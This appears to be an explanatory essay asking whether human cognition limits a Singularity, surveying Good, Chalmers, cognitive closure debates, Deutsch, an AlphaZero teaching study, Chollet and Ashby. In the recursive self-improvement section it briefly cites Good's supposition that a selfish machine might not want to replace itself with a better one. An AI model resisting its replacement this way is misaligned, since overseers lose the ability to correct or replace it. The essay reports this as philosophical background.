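# Does human cognition limit what a Singularity could achieve?

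## What does it mean to say that human minds limit the Singularity?

The technological Singularity, which many writers call an intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) builds a more capable one. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best human at nearly all intellectual work. The popular picture is of a god-like system that knows almost everything and can do almost anything.

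Some critics doubt that people could ever start such a process. They argue that human brains evolved for survival, not for designing minds greater than themselves. In *What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one participant argued that building human-level AI requires sufficiently advanced tools, and that building those tools requires sufficiently advanced understanding, which the human brain cannot reach because of its "hardware limitations". Computers don't have these limitations, the participant added, but people would already need that understanding to program them.

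The word "singularity" and the idea behind it have separate histories. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word into wide use with his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He remarked there that von Neumann apparently had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Alan Turing had already written in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers. Muehlhauser (2012) includes that passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

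### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Quotations often stop there, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes the rest of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

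In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a step missing from Good's reasoning. A machine more intelligent than humans would be better than humans at designing machines, so it could design something more intelligent than the best machine humans can design. Since humans designed this machine, it could design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

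In this loop, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that makes the next AI better, whether it changes itself or builds a successor. Good had considered both routes three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, but that people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

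The 1962 essay also sketched how people might get that far. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, but human forms existed for only about the last million. Good inferred from this that the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

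Good allowed that there might be a "ceiling" to the intelligence of machines, though he bet against it. If there was one, he thought it might last only until specially bred human geniuses attacked the problem. This is already a version of the objection from human minds, because the limit lies in the designers. In a note he raised a different possibility, that any brain, real or artificial, with more than a certain number of neurons would have insuperable problems of organisation. Cleverer designers could not overcome a limit of that kind. By 1965 he was also saying that the designers would need a better understanding of the human brain, of human thought, or of both. Critics who appeal to the brain's limitations think that people cannot gain that understanding.

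Chalmers broke the argument into parts, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which part fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. There are three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
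2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise assumes that nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters, and examples would be a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build. He supports the first two premises mainly by pointing to brain emulation, evolution and how easily people usually improve a technology once they have it. The third premise repeats Good's argument.

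In this debate, intelligence means the ability to solve a wide range of problems. Chalmers measures it wholly by behaviour, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities, including planning, learning, communicating, experimenting and cooperating. Neither definition provides a unit of measurement, so it is hard to say what counts as an explosion. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), pointed out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts that a change of scale can make the argument fail. He asks only for a scale that agrees well enough with ordinary judgements of who or what is more intelligent.

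An intelligence explosion need not be infinite, although in one version it is. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by AI designers, and that the designers run on the faster machines. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physics does not allow this, and he uses "singularity" only for Good's recursive process, with or without a gain in speed.

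### The proportionality thesis

The loop depends on two conditions. Let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the intelligence of the best system that x could create. The loop can start only if G′ exceeds G for human beings, meaning that people can create something more intelligent than themselves. A takeoff point is a level of intelligence at which a system can create something more intelligent than itself.

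Chalmers calls the other condition the proportionality thesis. A gain in intelligence must bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the best system it could create must be at least 10% more intelligent than the best its maker could create. If the thesis holds, gains compound. Starting from a first machine 10% above the human level, n generations multiply human intelligence by at least 1.1 to the power n, so a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one line of systems, for as many generations as superintelligence requires.

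A weaker statement sounds similar. In a comment on lukeprog's LessWrong post *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011), antigonus explained the difference, using IQ as a stand-in for machine intelligence. An AI with an IQ of 180 may be far better than a human at developing an AI with an IQ of 190, but that does not mean it can develop this successor faster than the human could develop the AI with an IQ of 180. The successor is harder to develop, so the designer's skill has to increase enough to match the added difficulty.

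Chalmers returned to the proportionality thesis in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries. He repeats a parody of Good's argument that he heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher in all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion" that hardly anyone expects. Chalmers thinks it far from clear that people can train a superteacher at all. He also thinks it unclear that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who then teach 10% better, because the capacity of the pupils' brains may bring diminishing returns. A defender of Good can answer that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects, but must then show that it does. Chalmers had expected the success of his own argument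 to depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible intelligences, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on them.

### Where the loop could break

Chalmers calls anything that would keep intelligence from amplifying itself a "structural obstacle," and he lists three possibilities. The first is limits in intelligence space, meaning that humans are already at or near the highest possible level of intelligence. The second is failure of takeoff, meaning that higher levels exist but human intelligence is not enough to create a system that reaches them. The third is diminishing returns, meaning that each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one. If a 10% gain led to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, improvement would never stop, but the total gain would be only about 21%. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as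 perhaps the most serious of the three.

A separate difficulty is that programming ability might amplify itself without improving the abilities that people care about, such as doing science, solving social problems, waging war or making peace. Chalmers suspects that intelligence correlates better with calculation than with wisdom. But the link can be indirect, since a system that is a superb designer and a poor scientist could still matter a great deal to science if it can design good scientists.

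Chalmers's remaining category, manifestation obstacles, covers capacities that exist but go unused because of a disaster, a lack of resources, or a choice by people or machines not to build the next system. He considers these the most serious obstacles, and a deliberate choice the most likely of them. They have little to do with the limits of human cognition, since people who decide against building a superintelligence may be able to build one.

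### Four meanings of "god-like"

In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), the investor Ian Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. Machines of very different ability could fit that description, so a limit that rules out some of them may leave others possible.

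In its most modest sense, "god-like" means better than any one human. Hogarth quotes the Go champion Ke Jie, who said the DeepMind program that beat him had become "like a god of Go". Ke Jie was describing superiority at a single game, whereas Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which *What good superintelligent AI* (2025) treats as canonical, requires surpassing the best human brains in practically every field.

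A machine could be more intelligent than any individual person and still be less intelligent than humanity as a whole. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *Why are we giving up on plain "superintelligence" so quickly?*, distinguish between surpassing individuals and surpassing humanity, and one of them uses "Overwhelming Superintelligence" for a machine that has surpassed humanity. Another participant would compare the combined intelligence of all machines with only the human intelligence that people can effectively coordinate.

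A third meaning is "as capable as physics allows." Chalmers sees some reason to expect an explosion to push speed and intelligence to that point. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy derives an upper bound on intelligence from the amount of matter in the universe available for building computers. Even a machine at that bound could not travel faster than light or know when a given radioactive atom will decay, two examples Walsh gives.

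Only the last meaning, all-knowing and all-powerful, fits the word literally. In *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, Erik Hoel uses "deistic" for the view that intelligence is a single scale with rocks at one end and god-like AI at the other. This view assumes that omniscience is possible, or at least something people could not distinguish from it. Writers who use such words often mean much less. Yampolskiy lists "omniscience" among the advantages of machines in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), and explains it as complete knowledge across all disciplines. A commenter on *Against Intelligence* who expects superintelligence to be very powerful agrees that it "is not literally omnipotence". A proof that no machine can know everything would not refute Chalmers's conclusion, which is about a machine roughly as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

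### Three claims in one objection

"Human cognition is the limit" can mean that evolved minds cannot understand or build a superintelligence. On a strong version of this claim, the obstacle is cognitive closure, meaning that the makeup of human minds prevents them from ever grasping certain truths. If the design of a superintelligence depends on such truths, no amount of time or effort will help. On a weaker version, the problem is just too difficult for people in practice. Walsh's objection to the usual argument for the Singularity depends on neither version. He writes that its defenders assume humans are intelligent enough to set off the Singularity, which is part of what they are trying to show.

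The claim, if true, limits people's ability to build a superintelligence, but it doesn't settle how capable one would be if it came about in some other way. A limit on people also doesn't automatically apply to the machines they build. That conclusion requires the further premise that people cannot make a machine without understanding whatever makes it intelligent. The last of the four steps in the LessWrong discussion supplies this premise.

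Walsh adds that people might build superhuman AI and still see no intelligence explosion. This is a separate claim that self-improvement stalls after it starts, and human minds need not be the cause. One of his reasons is that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at it. People find it much easier to improve at a particular task than to improve at learning in general, and the same may be true of machines. Such a stall would limit how fast superintelligence could arrive and how far self-improvement could take it, but it would not rule out superhuman machines. Walsh himself expected them within 30 or 40 years, although people might have to program much of the intelligence "painfully" themselves.

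Self-improvement would also stall if intelligence had an upper limit. *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, an article in Philosophy Now, argues that human-type intelligence is the most the universe can produce, because natural selection does not act on further gains. That would be a ceiling, a level of intelligence that a given process cannot pass. If it applied to engineering as well as to evolution, it would limit how capable any machine could become, no matter who built it or how slowly. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala separates the question of how much more capable than humans AI could become from the question of how easily it could acquire superhuman capability.

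The remaining claim is that intelligence does not become power. The commenter under *Against Intelligence* was answering the assertion that power "seems to be very unrelated to intelligence". In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues instead that big gaps in cognitive ability go with big gaps in the practical ability to shape the environment, as between humans and chimpanzees. Chalmers's correlation obstacle concerns the links between mental abilities, whereas this dispute is about what a mind with all those abilities could get done when it also needs materials, time and other people's cooperation.

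If intelligence does not become power, that limits only what a superintelligence could do. Someone who accepts this can still expect people to build one within ten years, and someone who is sure that people never will can still agree with Yudkowsky about what would happen if they did.

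## Are some problems closed to minds that evolved for survival?

Philosophers of mind developed the idea of cognitive closure to explain why certain old problems, above all consciousness, had resisted every attempt at a solution. They were not writing about how to design AI, but their arguments are still the most careful case that an evolved brain has limits that no effort can overcome. Anyone who says that such limits rule out a superintelligence has to rely on these arguments or supply others.

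In the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky divided questions into "problems," which human minds are equipped to solve, and "mysteries," which will always elude them. An unanswered question may be either. Vlerick (2014) notes in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* that heredity was an unsolved problem, not a mystery, before the discovery of DNA.

Chomsky argues in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014) that anyone who accepts modern biology should take it as obvious that there are mysteries, or problems beyond human understanding. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he expects genes to both enable and limit mental capacities in the same way. Rats cannot learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. People cannot navigate as ants and bees do, although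 they can sometimes match the result with instruments. Whether a problem is a mystery therefore depends on the kind of organism facing it. Chomsky thinks people should be grateful for their limits, since a mind without built-in limits would also lack built-in abilities.

### The argument from other animals

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave closure its usual definition. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property, or to a theory, if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property or an understanding of that theory. McGinn's examples in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) are monkeys, who cannot grasp what an electron is, and armadillos, who cannot do elementary arithmetic. A popular version of the argument uses dogs:

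1. The minds of other animals are products of evolution, and they are closed to some truths. A dog will never grasp prime numbers.
2. The human mind is a product of evolution too.
3. So the human mind is probably closed to some truths as well.

This is an argument from analogy, so true premises make its conclusion plausible but don't guarantee it. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares it to Thomas Reid's suggestion that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they have sunlight and moons. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds a reason to take the human case seriously, which is that natural selection tends not to produce abilities that don't help organisms reproduce, and our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children. But evolution also gives some grounds for optimism. Large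 brains use a lot of energy, and Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, doubt that such brains would have evolved if they had not enabled their owners to understand the world.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for the same conclusion without relying on evolution. Every mind has some internal structure, because things with no structure, such as bricks, don't have beliefs or learn anything. Any structure restricts the beliefs a mind can hold. Fodor concluded that there must be true and important thoughts that people cannot think. His reasoning covers every finite thinking system, evolved or built. If he is right, a superintelligence would have blind spots too, though not necessarily the same ones as people.

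McGinn went further and named a particular mystery, consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks people have only two ways to look for that property. Introspection acquaints them with their conscious states but does not reveal how these depend on the brain. Observing the brain reveals physical properties, none of which seems to help explain consciousness. In later work he proposed that people understand things by breaking them down into simple elements that combine according to laws, as in physics, linguistics and geometry, and that consciousness cannot be broken down in this way. Vlerick points out that people also practise economics, climate science and epidemiology, which rely on statistics and don't appear to follow this pattern.

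Fodor left open whether human minds can explain consciousness. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn for the London Review of Books, he wrote that pessimists extrapolate from a history of failure, whereas optimists remember that seemingly hopeless problems have been solved once somebody had a good idea. He added that nobody had yet had a good idea about consciousness.

### Does it matter that people can ask the question?

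Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, objected that the monkey is a poor model for the human situation. A monkey that cannot understand the answer to a question about electrons cannot understand the question either, so it is not baffled. People do understand questions about consciousness. Dennett therefore asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer. He also found the pessimism of Chomsky and Fodor hard to reconcile with their own views on language. Both had said that the human brain can parse infinitely many sentences. Dennett asked why, if people can understand all of them, they could not understand the ones that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness.

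The philosopher Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that it is a conceptual truth that people can formulate the solution to any problem they can formulate, because understanding a question involves understanding its possible answers. This seems right for yes-or-no questions. Someone who understands the question "Is there a largest prime number?" also understands both answers, though not necessarily the proof that there isn't one. The argument is much less convincing for questions about how something happens. A child can wonder how the Sun keeps shining without knowing any of the nuclear physics concepts the answer requires. The child can learn those concepts later, but Kriegel would need a reason to think that people can always do so.

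Demircioglu defends the analogy with animals by separating two ways an animal can fail to grasp a property. Closure is linguistic if the animal would have to understand questions about the property to grasp it, and non-linguistic if questions have nothing to do with it. Dennett's objection works only against analogies based on linguistic closure. Chimpanzees grasp many features of their surroundings without putting questions into words, so the lack of questions need not be what stops them from grasping others. Demircioglu also grants that people can ask about any property, because asking requires so little. Someone who asks what physicists mean by "space–time" has already asked about space–time. This concession helps the analogy, because when asking is so easy, being able to ask a question is weak evidence that we can understand the answer. A companion paper, *Human cognitive closure and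 mysterianism*, answers Kriegel directly.

McGinn himself responds that people may understand the question less well than they think. In *Interrogative Closure*, he distinguishes being unable to ask a question in any form from being able to ask only a clumsy substitute for it. When philosophers ask how the mind "depends on" or "emerges from" the brain, they borrow words from other subjects, and people may have no concept of the real relation. If so, the contrast with the monkey would be weaker. The idea is also very hard to test, because people who lacked the concept would not notice anything wrong.

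After this exchange, the animal analogy is still a reason to think that some problems may be closed to human minds. Kriegel accepted this, and wrote that nobody can presume an evolved mind to be immune to every form of ignorance in principle. But a critic of the Singularity needs to know which problems are closed, and the analogy does not identify them.

### True theories that nobody finds intuitive

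Vlerick accepts that biology restricts how people can represent the world, but denies that this must put any part of the world beyond them. One creature might pick out a point in space by its coordinates on two axes, while another divides space into ever smaller frames. Even if neither can think in the other's way, both can locate the same point to the same precision. Fodor overlooks this possibility when he infers from restricted thoughts that some truths are inaccessible. Vlerick claims only to show that this conclusion does not follow. There could still be facts that no human way of thinking captures.

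Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, draw a related distinction that has more bearing on AI, between having a true theory of something and grasping that theory intuitively. Either can occur without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, is easy to grasp but false. Hardly anyone can make intuitive sense of how quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in two places at once, but physicists use its equations to make extremely accurate predictions. Boudry and colleagues add the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many edges and corners it has, but they cannot picture it as they picture a cube.

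Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn confuses being bewildered by a problem with being unable to solve it. He concludes that people can never find the true theory of consciousness, but much of his evidence is that they feel bewildered when they think about it. If bewilderment showed that a theory was out of reach, people could never have developed quantum mechanics, which also bewilders them.

Chomsky would describe the same history differently. For Galileo and his contemporaries, understanding something meant knowing how a skilled craftsman could build a machine that did it. Newton's theory of gravity did not meet this standard because it has bodies acting on each other across empty space, an idea Newton himself thought absurd. In Chomsky's account, scientists never resolved the absurdity but got used to it, and lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to making theories about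 it intelligible. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, McGinn (2014) likewise lists among his tenets that understanding a theory differs from understanding what it is about.

The two sides disagree less here than their language suggests. Both allow that people can have a successful theory of something that still baffles them, but they disagree about whether to call that a limit on human knowledge. The distinction hardly matters to an engineer. A theory that correctly predicts what a machine will do is useful even if it doesn't feel intelligible, so a limit on what people find intuitive does not by itself limit what they can build.

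### Tools, writing and other people

Much of the argument for closure concerns a single brain working alone. Dennett granted that brains are probably incapable of long division, let alone calculus, without something to write on. People get around this limit by giving part of the work to tools. Writing stores what memory cannot hold, and mathematics lets people express ideas they could not form without it. No climate scientist can keep all the interacting parts of the climate in mind, so they run models on computers. Other people matter as much as tools do. Boudry and colleagues suggest that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community does.

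McGinn wrote that human beings can walk, can learn to swim with some trouble, and should not even attempt to fly. Vlerick answers that they do fly, in aeroplanes. We therefore can't judge what people can achieve with tools by what they can do unaided.

McGinn anticipated part of this reply. He thinks consciousness is hard because of the type of problem it is. He wrote that no increase in general intelligence would help his descendants if they still formed concepts from perception and introspection. More memory and faster calculation would not help them either. Vlerick answers that tools also change the way people reason. Immanuel Kant held that people could conceive of space and time only as separate and absolute. Einstein used mathematics and the work of earlier physicists to replace that conception, which an unaided person might never have been able to do.

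In The Conversation, Boudry uses a story to show how unsafe it is to predict the limits of human understanding. Alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago and find small bands of people with no writing or mathematics and almost entirely false beliefs about the wider world. They report that evolution has fitted these apes to think about medium-sized objects in low gravity, and that most of the cosmos is beyond them. Human biology has hardly changed since then, yet people now know about DNA, black holes and curved space-time.

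The story is a good answer to anyone who infers closure from the conditions in which brains evolved. It is weaker as evidence that no problem is closed, because it lists questions that people eventually answered and so leaves out any they cannot answer. Boudry and his colleagues also require believers in closure to show that no possible combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring a solution nearer, a requirement nobody could meet even if closure were real. They concede that human inquiry might one day come to an end, but they regard confident predictions of it as premature.

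If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to be more like a swamp than a wall. Progress could get slower and more expensive without ever becoming impossible. Max Planck had already observed that each advance in science makes the next one harder and demands a finer division of labour. Such a slowdown would delay the people trying to build a superintelligence, perhaps for a very long time, but it would not stop them as a wall would.

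### Are people universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch rejects the possibility of closure. He argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. His argument starts from the fact that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the human brain is universal in this sense and that human creativity can produce explanations without limit. If he is right, other minds could be faster or have more memory, but none of their thoughts would be permanently out of human reach. People could also use machines to make up the difference in speed and memory.

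Chomsky objects that an infinite range can still leave things out. The infinite set of English sentences contains no Greek ones, and the infinite set of whole numbers leaves out most numbers. In the same way, people might go on finding better explanations forever and still never reach certain truths. The objection also applies to Dennett's argument from the infinity of sentences, because Dennett takes for granted that a human language can express the right explanation.

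Deutsch can reply that universality is stronger than infinity, since a universal computer can perform every computation that any other computer can. But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. With enough paper, somebody who had never seen a chessboard could work through a chess program by hand and produce excellent moves without learning why they were good. Universality guarantees only that a person can follow the steps, not that anyone will discover the right program or understand what it means within a human lifetime.

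Boudry and colleagues use the comparison more cautiously. They suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only what their design allows, while human beings with their tools may be more like universal computers. It is hard to claim more than that, because nobody knows enough about how people form new concepts to say which kind of machine they resemble. Even if Deutsch is right, a superintelligence remains possible. A mind limited to thoughts that humans could have, but able to do a century of human thinking in an afternoon, would still be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

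### From consciousness to intelligence

Even if McGinn is right that people will never explain how brains produce consciousness, they might still build a machine that outperforms them in science or engineering. Chalmers's argument is about what a machine can do, not whether it is conscious, so this kind of closure would not undermine it.

Fodor's review makes a similar distinction. He thought cognitive science had made real progress in explaining how a material thing could reason, by treating reasoning as computation, and he noted that people understand computation well enough to build computers. He did not think consciousness was as well understood, partly because it was unclear that any ability depends on it. McGinn suspected that consciousness could not be kept separate from the rest of the mind for long. He thought that what a thought or experience is about is tied to what it is like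 to have it, so an explanation of thinking that ignores consciousness will be incomplete. This argument worried Fodor but did not convince him. He thought researchers had done remarkably well by studying thought and leaving consciousness aside.

AI developers have since done the same on a much larger scale. The systems that proved long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026 came from companies with no agreed theory of consciousness. McGinn's list of mysteries also includes meaning and knowledge, which seem more closely related to intelligence than consciousness does. But he is again claiming that people cannot explain these things, and people have built machines that write and translate without a complete explanation of meaning.

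A critic could claim instead that the design of intelligence is a mystery. In the case of consciousness, McGinn at least says where he thinks people can look for an answer and why they won't find it there. A comparable argument about intelligence would have to identify something that designers need to know and explain why human concepts can't reach it. The analogy with dogs does neither, and nor does a LessWrong participant's appeal to the brain's "hardware limitations", since those limitations might affect other subjects but not this one.

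Cognitive closure gives some reason to think that a superintelligence could know things people never will, even though it is also used to argue that people cannot build one. McGinn distinguishes problems that no possible mind could solve from problems that only some kinds of mind can solve, and he supposes that most closed problems are of the second kind. Chomsky imagines a differently structured intelligence that finds human mysteries simple and wonders why people cannot see the answers. A machine that formed its concepts differently from people might not share their blind spots, but one that formed them just as people do would, however fast it ran.

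### Can people follow what machines find?

If machines discover things that people did not know, researchers can test whether people can learn from them. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev, Tom McGrath and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became superhuman by playing against itself, without studying human games, so some of what it learned might be new to human players.

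The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones it had considered. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept only those that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then did better on other positions of the same type.

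In the human stage, four leading grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions without help. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had on the first set. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that human players lack but can learn.

The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on other material, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to the task or to AlphaZero's style. Players were also scored on whether they chose AlphaZero's move, and a grandmaster might learn to predict such moves without seeing everything that makes them good. The most important limitation for the question of closure is that the researchers first discarded concepts that another program could not learn from examples,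 which are also the ones most likely to be out of human reach. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman system has discovered on its own, but not how much they would be unable to learn.

People may also fail to understand a machine's discovery because they lack the time to study it. In mathematics, this could leave them with a correct result they don't understand, the situation Vlerick and Boudry described, even though no limit of the human mind caused it. A proof that a mathematician can't follow in an afternoon may become clear after a year's work. But if machines keep producing results faster than people can study them, more and more of what is known will be beyond human minds in practice, even if people could in principle understand all of it.

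## Can people build something more intelligent than themselves?

An intelligence explosion can start only if people can create a machine more intelligent than they are. François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that no single mind can create a mind more intelligent than itself. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the central passage, in which he writes that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Chollet calls this "a purely empirical statement" and concludes that one person, in one lifetime, cannot design intelligence. Mind Matters then asks why anyone expects people to design a machine that can.

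Chollet thought that civilization, with its books, computers, mathematics and science, might eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any one person. But he thought that such a machine, like an individual human, could not create something more intelligent than itself alone. The writer Ted Chiang took a similar view in The New Yorker in 2021. According to de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, Chiang argued that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of civilization, not of individuals.

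In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one participant objected that the same reasoning would count against anyone ever solving any unsolved problem. By 1900, billions of people had lived and died without building a working aeroplane. Most people who have ever lived never tried to build AI, and the great majority died before there were computers, so their failure to build it is weak evidence of what someone with a computer can do.

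Chollet could answer that this is his point. The builders of the first aeroplanes needed engines, workshops and records of earlier attempts, and AI researchers need far more. This is hard to dispute, but a machine wouldn't necessarily be as helpless as one person without a civilization, because it can start with most of what civilization has written down, and people can run many copies of it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agreed with parts of the essay, noted that simulating a large, fast population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery. Even if only a civilization can build a superior mind, a big enough population of machines might serve as that civilization.

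In his reply to Chollet for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky also questioned how much intelligence people gain by working together. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky explains the result by arguing that speech is a slow way to connect brains, so a thousand people fall far short of a thousand times one person's ability. But a single game is weak evidence, and thousands of people can divide up the work of building an AI system more easily than the choice of a chess move.

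The human brain may be close to the best design that evolution could reach for surviving as a hunter-gatherer in Africa, so that almost any small change would make it worse. But it need not be close to the best design for inventing algorithms, which natural selection never rewarded. Better designers than people are therefore probably possible, which helps the later steps of the loop, but the first step still depends on people as they are. Even if genetic engineering made the average person 10% more intelligent than Einstein, a sceptic could say this might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard the problem is until somebody solves it.

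### Can a machine do more than its designer?

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Critics have often taken this to mean that a machine cannot be cleverer than its programmer. But a person can know every instruction in a program without knowing what the program will do. Someone who writes a chess program, for example, usually cannot say which move it will choose.

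In the late 1940s, John von Neumann considered a more general version of the worry, that anything can make only things simpler than itself. Machine tools make parts simpler than themselves, but living things produce offspring as complex as themselves, and over many generations evolution has produced far more complex ones. Von Neumann proposed that machines above some threshold of complexity can build machines at least as complex as themselves, while those below it can build only simpler ones.

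Von Neumann described how a machine above the threshold could work. One part builds whatever a description specifies, another part copies descriptions, and the machine carries a description of itself. It builds a new machine from the description and then gives that machine a copy. If the description also includes an extra device, the new machine will have it and be more complex than its parent. The design shows that a product need not be simpler than its maker. But it doesn't show whether a machine can build a more intelligent one, and something still has to supply a useful addition.

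The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, explained how a designer of ordinary ability might get more intelligence out of a machine than he put in. He compared this to a stoker shovelling coal, who can keep a whole factory running because the burning coal releases much more energy than he uses to move it into the furnace. A medieval engineer who knew about levers and pulleys could have ruled this out by arguing that no machine worked by a man will ever do more work than the man does.

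Ashby thought intelligence could be amplified in the same way, because he saw it as selection, or picking the right answer from all the possible ones. The designer selects a device, and the device does most of the selecting. Suppose a man knows two plumbers and decides to phone one of them. His decision is a selection of one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Both select the same plumber, but the secretary selects from a much larger set.

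Ashby's machine, the Homeostat, had four connected boxes whose needles had to settle at the centre. When they did not, it tried new settings from a random list of about 300,000 until they did. Ashby specified the result he wanted without knowing which settings would produce it. In an earlier paper, he asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He answered that a machine can show more design than its designer put in if it can learn from experience, because part of its design then comes from its environment.

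Random trial alone does not get very far. Ashby calculated that the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, spell out a particular 13-symbol equation (73 bits) more than 100,000 times a second. At the same rate of collisions, a second given equation of that length would directly follow the first only about once in three billion years. To find long and complicated answers, a machine must recognise partial progress and build on it.

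### The argument from evolution

Natural selection builds on partial progress without foresight. Chalmers's evolutionary argument is that since this process produced human-level intelligence, people should be able to produce it much faster by using their own intelligence. He concludes that people will create human-level AI unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that one planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Every evolved intelligent species will find the same, however rare such species are. Human existence alone therefore may not show that intelligence evolves easily. This is an observation selection effect,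 a bias in what people observe that comes from the conditions needed to observe at all.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind. All evolved observers find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so finding this is no evidence of whether intelligence evolves easily. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. There will be vastly more observers if intelligence evolves easily, so this assumption almost rules out that humans were a fluke. Many people think this conclusion is reached too easily. The same assumption implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain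 of it.

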